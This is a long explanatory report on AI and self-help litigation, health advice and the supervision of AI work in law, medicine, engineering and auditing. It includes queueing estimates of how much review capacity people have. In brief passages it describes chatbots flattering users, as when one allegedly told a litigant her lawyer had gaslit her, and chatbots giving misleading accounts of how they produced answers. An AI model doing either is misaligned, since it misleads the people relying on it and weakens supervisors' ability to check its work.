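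We can conclude very little from the win rates. Flagged plaintiffs won 6.4% of their cases that ended in a clear judgment, and unflagged plaintiffs won 8.4%. But only 47 flagged cases ended that way, so 6.4% is three wins, and the difference is far from statistically significant. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reported both rates without mentioning this. Both rates are also higher than the 1% in the previous study because Cohen-Sasson counted wins as a share of judgments, while Shah and Levy counted them as a share of all outcomes, including dismissals and settlements.

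*The New Pro Se* offers three explanations for the higher dismissal rate. A chatbot may add citations and legal language without adding the specific facts that federal judges look for. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases that they would once have abandoned. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make a weak case feel strong, as when Dela Torre's chatbot allegedly told her that her lawyer had gaslit her. The paper's data cannot separate these explanations. Many recent cases were also still open, and the ones that had ended may not be typical.

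### What caused the rise

Neither study can show that AI caused the extra lawsuits, as Shah and Levy acknowledge about their own. Everyone got access to the chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with, only earlier years. Cohen-Sasson never observed anyone using AI, and his style score could miss people who used a chatbot for research or translation and wrote the complaint in their own words.

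Zhang and colleagues, who all work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, partly made up for the missing comparison group by comparing other litigants with prisoners in the same 89 districts. A change in a court's fees or the way it records cases should have affected both groups similarly. Instead, by fiscal 2025 the self-represented share among other litigants had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to the share among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. Prisoners already represented themselves about 90% of the time, so their share had little room to rise, but the difference remains clear when measured in odds, which partly corrects for this.

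Prisoners are a weak control group for events that mostly affect people outside prison, and several such events occurred. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites rising household debt and missed payments, since people who fall behind tend to end up in court and can't afford lawyers. It also cites federal cutbacks in 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers froze new litigation, which left people to bring such cases themselves. The largest annual jump came that year, and growth was strongest in civil rights and consumer cases, as one would expect if the cutbacks contributed.

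The economic explanation has some precedent. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that self-represented federal filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But lawyers' filings also move with the economy, and in the court statistics that Zhang and colleagues used, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, through that recession and the pandemic. They also looked at California small claims, where lawyers may not appear and the plaintiff fills in a one-page form. Those filings did not rise. Hardship should have increased them too, while a chatbot saves little work on a single page. This is the best evidence that easier drafting matters, though it comes from one state.

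AI probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has measured how much, and it is unclear how many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer. A large move away from lawyers is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues count 21% more cases with lawyers on both sides in fiscal 2025 than in 2022, though slightly fewer than in 2019, and household spending on legal services remained above its earlier trend.

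### Access and workload

People disagree about whether the new filings are good news. Those who worry about the courts point to the fixed number of judges. Only Congress can create new federal judgeships, and the last comprehensive expansion was in 1990. A court has to read even a badly drafted complaint, and reading self-represented people's filings liberally takes more of a judge's time. According to *The New Pro Se*, litigants can start using a public chatbot immediately, while courts have to deal with procurement, ethics and reliability first. Law360 Pulse quotes Patrick Schiltz, a judge in Minnesota, who told one plaintiff that nobody can "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them.

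Georgetown Law objects to calling these people a burden. They use the only help they can afford, and companies that file debt-collection lawsuits in bulk can use AI too. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities for racial discrimination over his son's rejected applications. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was a "game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits. Having a grievance heard can also matter to people who lose.

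Shah and Levy's quarterly counts of cases that ended within 180 days offer support to both sides. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, so hundreds more people each quarter got something from the other side. Dismissals by judges also rose, from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500. How to weigh these increases against each other depends on how many of the dismissed claims deserved a hearing and what the settlements were worth, which the court records don't show.

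Banning people without lawyers from using chatbots would be hard to enforce and would block some valid claims. *The New Pro Se* recommends that courts train staff and sort incoming filings better. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges, or letting judges use more AI.

### Invented cases

Some of the extra work comes from court decisions invented by chatbots, which can produce a convincing case name, citation and summary. People without legal databases find these inventions harder to notice than lawyers do. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court rulings on AI-invented material includes hundreds that involve self-represented litigants.

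Felicity Harber contested a tax penalty in the United Kingdom in 2023 and gave the tribunal nine decisions in which other taxpayers had supposedly succeeded with similar excuses. All nine were made up. The tribunal accepted that she did not know this and rejected her appeal on its merits. It added that looking for such cases wastes time and public money. A Missouri appeals court was stricter in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024). Only two of the 24 cases in Jonathan Karlen's brief were real, and the court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs. He said that he had paid an online consultant to write the brief and had not known that the consultant used AI.

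Judges have sanctioned many lawyers for citing cases invented by AI, but a self-represented person has no licence to lose. Courts tend to begin with a warning, and can then strike out the filing, impose costs, dismiss the case or require the person to get permission before filing again. Financial penalties do little to deter people who have no money. Free databases such as CourtListener in the United States and BAILII in the United Kingdom have made checking easier, because anyone can look up a case by name. Finding the case doesn't show that the citation is accurate, since a chatbot can also cite a real decision for a point the decision does not support.

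### Whether chats are private

People who prepare a case with a chatbot leave a written record of their doubts, their weak points and their strategy. When someone discusses the same things with a lawyer, attorney-client privilege normally keeps their confidential communications about legal advice from the other side. American courts also protect "work product", the material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

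In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protection covered documents a defendant had created with a chatbot (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with securities and wire fraud, had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to produce about 31 documents on his legal position and possible defences. The FBI seized them after his arrest.

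Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* describes three reasons the court denied attorney-client privilege for Heppner's conversations with Claude. First, an AI system is not a lawyer and cannot have a client. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because the provider's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice in the sense that matters for privilege, since his lawyers had not told him to use it. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

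Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* says Heppner waived privilege by typing privileged information into the tool. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says using AI does not automatically waive privilege, because the judge applied ordinary rules that are not specific to AI. Under those rules, the result might be different if a lawyer directed the client to use the tool, or if a contract with the provider kept the conversations confidential.

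Unlike Heppner, people without lawyers have no attorney-client privilege to lose. But the work-product rule in federal civil cases also covers what a party prepares personally. A federal court in Michigan applied that rule in *Warner v. Gilbarco* a week before Rakoff's written opinion in *Heppner*. The case involved a woman who had used ChatGPT while conducting her own employment case. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes *Warner* as protecting AI-assisted work product. *Heppner* and *Warner* are both trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges. Until appeals courts rule, it is safer for someone preparing a lawsuit to assume that the other side may read their chats, and to be especially careful in a criminal case.

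### Looking after one's own health

People make most decisions about their own health without any professional. They can rest, buy non-prescription medicines, monitor their blood pressure or refuse a treatment their doctor recommends. A chatbot can explain test results, suggest possible causes of a symptom and how urgent it seems, and prepare questions for an appointment. Patients often have nothing to sign until a clinic asks them to consent to a procedure. Unlike in a court case, no clerk or opposing lawyer will notice a mistake, so much depends on whether the user gets the right answer from the chatbot.

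*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by University of Oxford researchers with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, ten in all, written by doctors. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

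When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. The people who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing the level of care.

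Participants often left out important details in their conversations with the models, and the models gave some misleading answers. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words and received opposite advice. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

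The participants were healthy people acting out a story, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better follow-up questions, so a new trial could come out differently. It would have to include users again. Higher medical exam scores would not be enough to show that current models help users more, because the models in the trial could already give most of the correct answers.

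Users can reduce the first problem by telling the chatbot their age, their other illnesses and medicines, when the symptoms began and how they have changed, and by asking what other information would help. If the right treatment is a prescription medicine, they will still need a prescription, however well they understand the condition. They can take the same list of symptoms and medicines to the appointment.

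## Putting AI under a licensed person's supervision

The doctor at that appointment may be using AI too, perhaps to summarize the patient's records or suggest a diagnosis. Unlike the patient, the doctor is acting for someone else, which requires a licence the doctor already has. Regulators mostly apply an old rule to this situation instead of writing new ones. That rule lets licensed people use unlicensed help if they supervise it and take responsibility for the result.

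Licensed professionals supervised unlicensed helpers long before they had computers. English solicitors delegated work to unqualified clerks, and the House of Lords recognized the practice in 1883. This arrangement assumes that the helper is a person, so it is unclear how well it works for software.

### The American rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary organization of lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes. Rule 5.1 requires a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and it requires the same of any lawyer who directly supervises another. Rule 5.3 applies both duties to the oversight of helpers who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and investigators. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires managers to have measures that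 give "reasonable assurance" that a helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

Under this rule, lawyers are responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they ordered or knowingly approved it. Under the Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules*, a partner or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learn of the misconduct in time to avoid or limit the harm but fail to act. A lawyer who trained a paralegal properly and checked her work sensibly may therefore have broken no rule if she forges a client's signature. The official comment, published by the North Dakota Courts, adds that supervisors should take into account that nonlawyers have no legal training and are not subject to professional discipline.

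### Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, on 29 July 2024, applying its rules to chatbots, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *ABA Issues Comprehensive Formal Ethics Opinion on Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI*. The opinion is advice and does not bind the states. Regulators in several states, including California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania, had already issued guidance, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*.

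For competence, the committee expects lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become AI experts. They must also verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts need not reread them all if the tool's summaries of a smaller set proved accurate when checked by hand. Lawyers may not leave work that needs their own judgement, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim, to AI alone. Before filing anything in court, they must review the analysis as well as the citations, and correct errors such as a missing precedent that the court must follow.

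Some AI tools learn from what users type, so one client's confidential information could surface in an answer to someone else. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, what information it would receive, and how others might use that information against the client.

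The committee asks managers to set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits, and asks supervisors to make sure that staff are trained and follow the rules. A firm that buys a tool from an outside company should look into its reliability and security, as it would with other contractors.

Summaries of the opinion differ on whether it classifies AI as "nonlawyer assistance", the phrase in the title of Rule 5.3. This part of the opinion covers the people who use the tool and the companies that supply it, and does not declare the tool itself to be a nonlawyer under a lawyer's supervision. The Florida Bar's earlier Opinion 24-1, issued in January 2024, is more direct. It acknowledges that the state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but treats many of the same standards as useful guidance for AI and tells lawyers to review the AI's work much as they would a paralegal's.

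The classification matters most after a mistake. A lawyer who reasonably supervised a human assistant may not be responsible under Rule 5.3 for the assistant's misconduct. A chatbot's mistake can't be another person's misconduct, so the lawyer has to defend the text under the rules on competence and honesty to the court, as if they had written it.

The committee's advice on fees has met more resistance. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, so a lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter the facts can charge for that and for reviewing the draft, but not for the time the drafting would have taken without AI. The committee adds that it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee if AI makes the work much faster. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 instead concludes that saving time with AI does not by itself make an unchanged fee unreasonable, since a fee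 also reflects the lawyer's skill and the value of the result.

State bodies have mostly interpreted their existing rules, as the New York City Bar's ethics committee did soon after the ABA. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, lets lawyers, judges and self-represented litigants use AI without disclosing it in their pleadings, but each of them is accountable for the final product.

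### Doctors, engineers and auditors

Doctors can delegate many tasks, but their responsibility for the result depends on where they practise. The Texas Occupations Code lets a physician delegate a medical act to a properly trained person if a reasonable physician would consider the delegation sound, and the physician stays responsible for the act. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council's guidance *Delegation and referral* (2024) makes doctors accountable to the Council for the decision to delegate and for the patient's overall care, but not for what the other person then does.

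The British approach works because a nurse, for example, answers to her own regulator, while a diagnostic program does not. In its 2024 guidance on AI, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI system's recommendations. It expects them to be able to give reasons for following or rejecting one.

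Engineers have the strictest version of the rule. In the United States, a professional engineer may put their seal on a drawing only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The national council of licensing boards, NCEES, defines this in its Model Law as "direct control and personal supervision". The National Society of Professional Engineers explains that the engineer has to take an active part from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings that someone else prepared, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

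The NSPE's ethics board applied this to AI in Case 24-2, about an engineer who used AI tools to help prepare a report and design documents. He checked the report against professional literature but gave the design only a high-level review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to AI drafting tools in themselves.

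The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires the partner in charge of an audit to supervise the whole team. Under its supervision standard, how closely the partner must do so depends on the risk that the accounts are wrong and on each team member's knowledge and skill. Audit firms told the board's staff in 2024 that they expected the same supervision of work done with generative AI, and that the people using it remained responsible for the work. Auditors also have to document more than other professions do. The file must show an experienced auditor with no connection to the job what the team did, who did it, who reviewed it and when.

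### *Mazur* and the conduct of litigation

In September 2025 an English High Court judge, Mr Justice Sheldon, held that an employee without a practising certificate may assist a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The case arose when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys tried to recover unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. It hired another firm, where a senior employee without a certificate ran the case. Conducting litigation without authorization is a crime, so the ruling put many ordinary law firms and law centres at risk of committing offences.

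The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), a professional body for lawyers who are mostly not solicitors, won its appeal on 31 March 2026. In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal based its reasoning on the words "carry on the conduct of litigation". The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" those tasks is to direct, control and be responsible for them. An unauthorized employee can therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who remains responsible, because the solicitor carries on the litigation. The amount of supervision depends on the work. The solicitor may need to approve some steps in advance, but in routine cases regular meetings and checks on a sample of the employee's work may be enough.

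Coupland (2026), the chief executive of CILEX, confirms that there will be no further appeal in *Mazur*. Lady Justice Andrews, one of the three judges, cautioned that an offence still occurs if an unauthorized person is really running the case and not doing so on behalf of an authorized one (LexisNexis, 2026).

The dispute was about people, and the ruling doesn't settle how the law applies to AI. While the appeal was pending, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called it "unresolved" whether AI may make key decisions that would amount to conducting litigation if a person made them (Legal Futures, *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*). Garfield, a regulated law firm that uses AI to collect debts, said it had no concerns because its technology was not conducting litigation.

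The Court of Appeal's reasoning probably helps firms like Garfield, as long as their solicitors actually direct the cases. Software cannot be responsible for the tasks it performs, so what matters is whether a solicitor is responsible for them. A solicitor who gives a program fixed instructions for issuing routine claims and checks a sample of the results is in much the same position as one who gives the claims to paralegals. If the program also decides which claims to settle and nobody reviews those decisions, it is hard to identify any authorized person who is carrying on the litigation.

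The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) revised its guidance on 12 June 2026, after the judgment (SRA, 2026). The SRA's *Effective supervision* lists signs that an unauthorized person has taken over a case, such as deciding strategy, making substantive decisions about the proceedings, or dealing with the court as if responsible for them. A firm could apply the same list to an AI agent. The guidance's two short paragraphs on AI call for appropriate human review and an authorized individual who keeps ultimate responsibility.

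People without lawyers can delegate less. According to the Court of Appeal, they have a personal right to conduct their own litigation but no right to delegate it to an unauthorized third party. Someone who files a claim drafted by a chatbot is still conducting their own case. It is less clear whether that holds when an AI agent issues the claim, serves the documents and meets the deadlines. In earlier cases about human helpers, judges asked whether the helper had done purely mechanical tasks or had assumed responsibility for the litigation. A court might treat the agent as the litigant's tool, or it might ask the same question about the company that runs the agent.

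### Lawyers who did not check

A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows how supervision can fail even after someone catches the AI's errors. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a lawyer in a personal injury case had used Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. When a law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented in the motion. He granted part of the motion but fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

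The clerk did what a second reader should do. The lawyer then knew that the tool had invented quotations in this document, but relied on the same tool to find and fix them.

English judges have put some of the responsibility on managers. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers check AI research against authoritative sources. American firms have a similar duty under Rule 5.1.

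*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites Charlotin's database for a worldwide total of more than 2,000 court decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Earlier in 2026, The Straits Times reported 1,600, of which 1,116 came from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Most involve people representing themselves. In the United Kingdom, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

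These figures undercount false filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that opponents and judges miss many fabrications, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database. The increase may be partly due to judges now knowing what to look for. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI text.

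Knowing the kinds of error helps a supervisor more than knowing the total. Legal Reader cites an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, of 3,609 documented errors. In 53% of them the cited case did not exist, 26% misdescribed a real case, and 20% attributed a false quotation to a judge. Looking up the name of each case would have caught only about half of these errors. To catch the rest, someone has to open the decision and check the quotation, or understand the decision well enough to see that it was misdescribed.

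### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

The old supervision rule already covers helpers outside the regulator's reach. A paralegal has no licence to lose, so the rule puts the duty on the lawyer. People who doubt that supervision can work for AI often object that nobody can discipline a machine, but this matters less than it first seems, because the same rule can apply. Unlike an AI system, though, a paralegal has a job to lose, as well as a reputation, which gives her reasons of her own to be careful or to admit that she found nothing.

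Some of the methods a firm uses to train a paralegal also work with an AI system. The firm can give it instructions and sample documents, and test it on old files where the right answer is known. A good paralegal who passes the test in March will probably still be good in June, but the supplier of an AI system may have replaced the underlying model by then, so the firm has to repeat the test.

Supervisors can't check a chatbot's work well by questioning it. A paralegal who is asked where she found a case can usually show her supervisor, but a chatbot may answer with another plausible sentence that may not describe how it produced the first. A tool that links each statement to a document helps, because the supervisor can open the document and rely on that instead.

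Supervisors also learn what mistakes to expect from an assistant. They may know that one is careless with dates and another misses deadlines, and a junior who is out of their depth often writes a hesitant draft. A chatbot's invented cases come with no such warning. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in the report The Straits Times published, that AI can easily fake legal citations because they all follow the same format.

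Human assistants can fail in the same way when they follow a template as mechanically as software would. In a fictional example from the SRA, six paralegals use one detailed template to advise buyers of new homes. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals do not know that they should also read the leases. The partner in charge samples none of their work and does not investigate the first complaints, and clients receive wrong advice for more than five years. AI makes this failure more likely because a firm can use one system for work it once divided among people who made different mistakes.

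Drawing on *Mazur* and the cases on AI misuse, a pessimistic article in the Law Gazette compares the supervising lawyer to a fuse, which absorbs the failure without directing the current. It argues that firms can avoid this if they reorganize authority and responsibility when they bring in AI.

Checking the output may be enough when the checker can compare each statement with an independent source. A judge who reads a brief needs the citations to be real and the argument to be sound, and if a lawyer has confirmed both, it doesn't matter whether a paralegal, a chatbot or the lawyer wrote the first draft. Checking works less well when the mistake is an omission. A reader can't tell from a contract summary alone which clause it left out, and Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client, which no citation checker will flag. The engineers' rule addresses this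 problem, because a finished drawing may not show which loads or soil conditions the designer forgot to consider.

Whether a supervisor can check only the final product depends on the work. The SRA accepts that this may be enough in advisory or transactional work, but expects supervisors to follow more complex matters as they develop.

### How to supervise a piece of AI work

The supervisor starts by deciding what to delegate. In another of the SRA's examples, one solicitor at a firm that handles small road accident claims is responsible for the work of three legal executives and five paralegals. The staff may draft letters to medical experts and summarize the experts' reports, but the solicitor personally decides whether a report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. An AI system could take over the drafting and summarizing without changing that division. The solicitor should write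 down the division and the problems that the system must escalate, or hand to a person.

The SRA wants firms to base the depth of checking on the risk to the client, the judgement the work requires, and the experience of whoever does it. A small sample can be enough for low-risk, standardized work, provided it includes files that the assistant did not flag. The SRA does not accept a small sample of high-risk work, even when there are too many files to realistically read them all. It also rejects an arrangement in which a busy solicitor looks at ten paralegals' work every few months. The amount of AI output one person can properly review is a separate limit. The table suggests how the depth of checking might vary.

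| Task for the AI system | Likely mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Find cases for a brief | An invented case, a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling | Open every case, find the quotation and read the passage around it |
| Summarize 500 contracts | A missed clause | Read a sample in full, including contracts with no reported problems, and widen it if errors appear |
| Fill in routine letters | An outdated template | Approve the template, sample the letters, and review both when the law or the facts behind them change |
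| Suggest whether to settle | A poor judgement, or a fact that the system never received | Read the file and form a view before looking at the suggestion |

The firm then records the arrangement and the reasons for it. The SRA suggests e-mails, file notes and time records as evidence of supervision, though it doesn't suggest recording every informal discussion of a draft. For AI work, the firm should also record which tool and version produced the draft, what the reviewer compared it with and what they changed. Auditors already keep similar records. These records would also help a lawyer who has to explain a mistake to a judge.

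Some firms told the SRA that a partner or senior solicitor must approve every court document before it goes out. That approval is worth little if the partner sees only the finished document and assumes that someone else has checked it. A partner who doesn't know where a quotation came from should find it in the original decision or remove it before signing.

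## Working out how much AI work people can sign for

A partner who traces every quotation to its source will sign fewer documents in a week than one who doesn't. Sign-off therefore has a capacity, and a firm can estimate it before deciding how much work to give an AI system. The estimate needs five numbers:

- T, the minutes a reviewer has for this work each day;
- e, the share of items that the AI system escalates to a person;
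- s, the share of the remaining items that the reviewer checks;
- r, the minutes one check takes;
- h, the minutes one escalated case takes.

The number of items the reviewer can clear in a day is then

T / ((1 − e) × s × r + e × h)

The number of items a reviewer can clear in a day is their available time divided by the average time they spend per item, counting items that nobody opens. A reviewer with 360 minutes a day might need 4 minutes for a check and 8 for an escalated case. If the system escalates 28 of every 100 items, those cases take 224 minutes and checking the other 72 takes 288. That makes 512 minutes per 100 items, so the reviewer clears about 70 a day.

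| Share escalated | Share of the rest checked | Minutes per item | Items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | All | 5.12 | 70 |
| 28% | One in ten | 2.53 | 142 |
| 5% | All | 4.20 | 86 |
| 5% | One in ten | 0.78 | 462 |

When 28% of items are escalated, checking only one in ten of the rest no more than doubles a reviewer's output, to 142 items, because the escalated items then take up 319 of the 360 minutes. Checking none of the rest would raise that only to about 161. When 5% are escalated, the same cut in checking raises output more than fivefold. The escalation rate can therefore limit output more than the sampling rate does. Halving it from 28% to 14%, while checking one in ten of the rest, would raise output from 142 items to about 246, not far short of the 285 that two reviewers would clear at the 28% rate.

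A developer can lower the escalation rate unsafely by making the system decide doubtful cases itself, which puts them among the items the reviewer mostly doesn't read. The rate falls safely if the system gets better at the work, if it collects missing information before escalating a case, or if the firm stops sending it cases it can't handle.

### How long a check takes

The 4 minutes in the example are an assumption, and a firm should time its own reviewers. *For the record*, a review of voice software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft, so a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. The editing matters because, in notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

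Checking AI drafts can also take up all the time they save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages in primary care. Doctors who received AI drafts spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. A firm that measures only how fast AI produces drafts would miss the time people spend checking them.

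### Why delay rises near full load

A reviewer who can clear 70 items a day should accept fewer than 70, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer with little spare time will still have a backlog from one busy hour when the next one comes.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to work that people do with AI. It gives the average time an item waits before anyone starts on it:

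wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per item

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills, and c² measures how much the time per item varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). The steep rise comes from the factor ρ / (1 − ρ), which is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

For the reviewer who checks everything and receives 28% of items as escalated cases, the formula gives these waits:

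| Items arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 56 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 63 | 90% | 25 minutes |
| 67 | 95% | 58 minutes |
| 71 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 63 to 67 items a day more than doubles the wait. The figures assume that items arrive at random and that unfinished ones stay in the queue overnight. Work that arrives in bursts, for example before a deadline, waits longer.

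### Errors that come back

Some errors pass review and return later as complaints, corrections or repairs, often to the same team. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and adds more than two hours of work on average. The AI route is still faster on average, at 51 minutes. But its times vary much more, because most tasks take half an hour and a few take far longer, so c² in the formula rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

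That variation can lengthen the queue even though the average task is shorter. If the team would be busy half the time working by hand, tasks would wait 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If it would be busy 90% of the time by hand, they would wait about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the time saved keeps the team further from full load. The waits are equal when the team would be busy about 76% of the time by hand.

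A team with more work than it can do by hand can keep up by using AI only if review and expected rework take less human time than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through the AI system. With these figures, a team with 10% more work than it can handle would have to route about 61% of its tasks through AI. With 20% more work, even routing all of them would not be enough.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in a workplace. They also treat the team as one pool of attention, but in many offices only a few senior people can review difficult work. If another department or customers have to deal with the errors, the team will record only the half hour of review, and using AI will appear to take less time than it does.

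Rework also lowers the earlier capacity estimate. If the reviewer who clears 462 items lets through one serious error in every 50, and each error takes an hour to repair, repairs add an average of 1.2 minutes per item. That is more time than the review itself takes, and it cuts capacity from 462 items to about 182.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a medium-sized software company as their output grew beyond what their reviewers could handle. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. The company provided AI coding tools with no limits on use.

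The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive before they started. The analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never took up the tools.

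Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, since output rose across the whole company in the same months. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

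The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company moved much of the reviewing to software:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

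People approved about half of all pull requests without a comment throughout the period. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Almost all the additional reviews were therefore silent approvals, which can follow a careful reading but leave no evidence of it.

Delays also followed the pattern queueing theory predicts. In 2025, the time within which 90% of changes were finished rose to about 66 hours, then fell as more changes skipped human review. For changes that a person commented on, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

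He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they can't rule out slower damage. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the researchers think its gains are better read as an upper limit than as typical.

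Public code projects show some of the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Reviewers passed those from newcomers faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core developers.

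### Agreeing with a wrong answer

A reviewer can read the work and still miss what is wrong with it. Researchers have measured the over-trust in automated systems that the Law Commission describes, and they call it automation bias.

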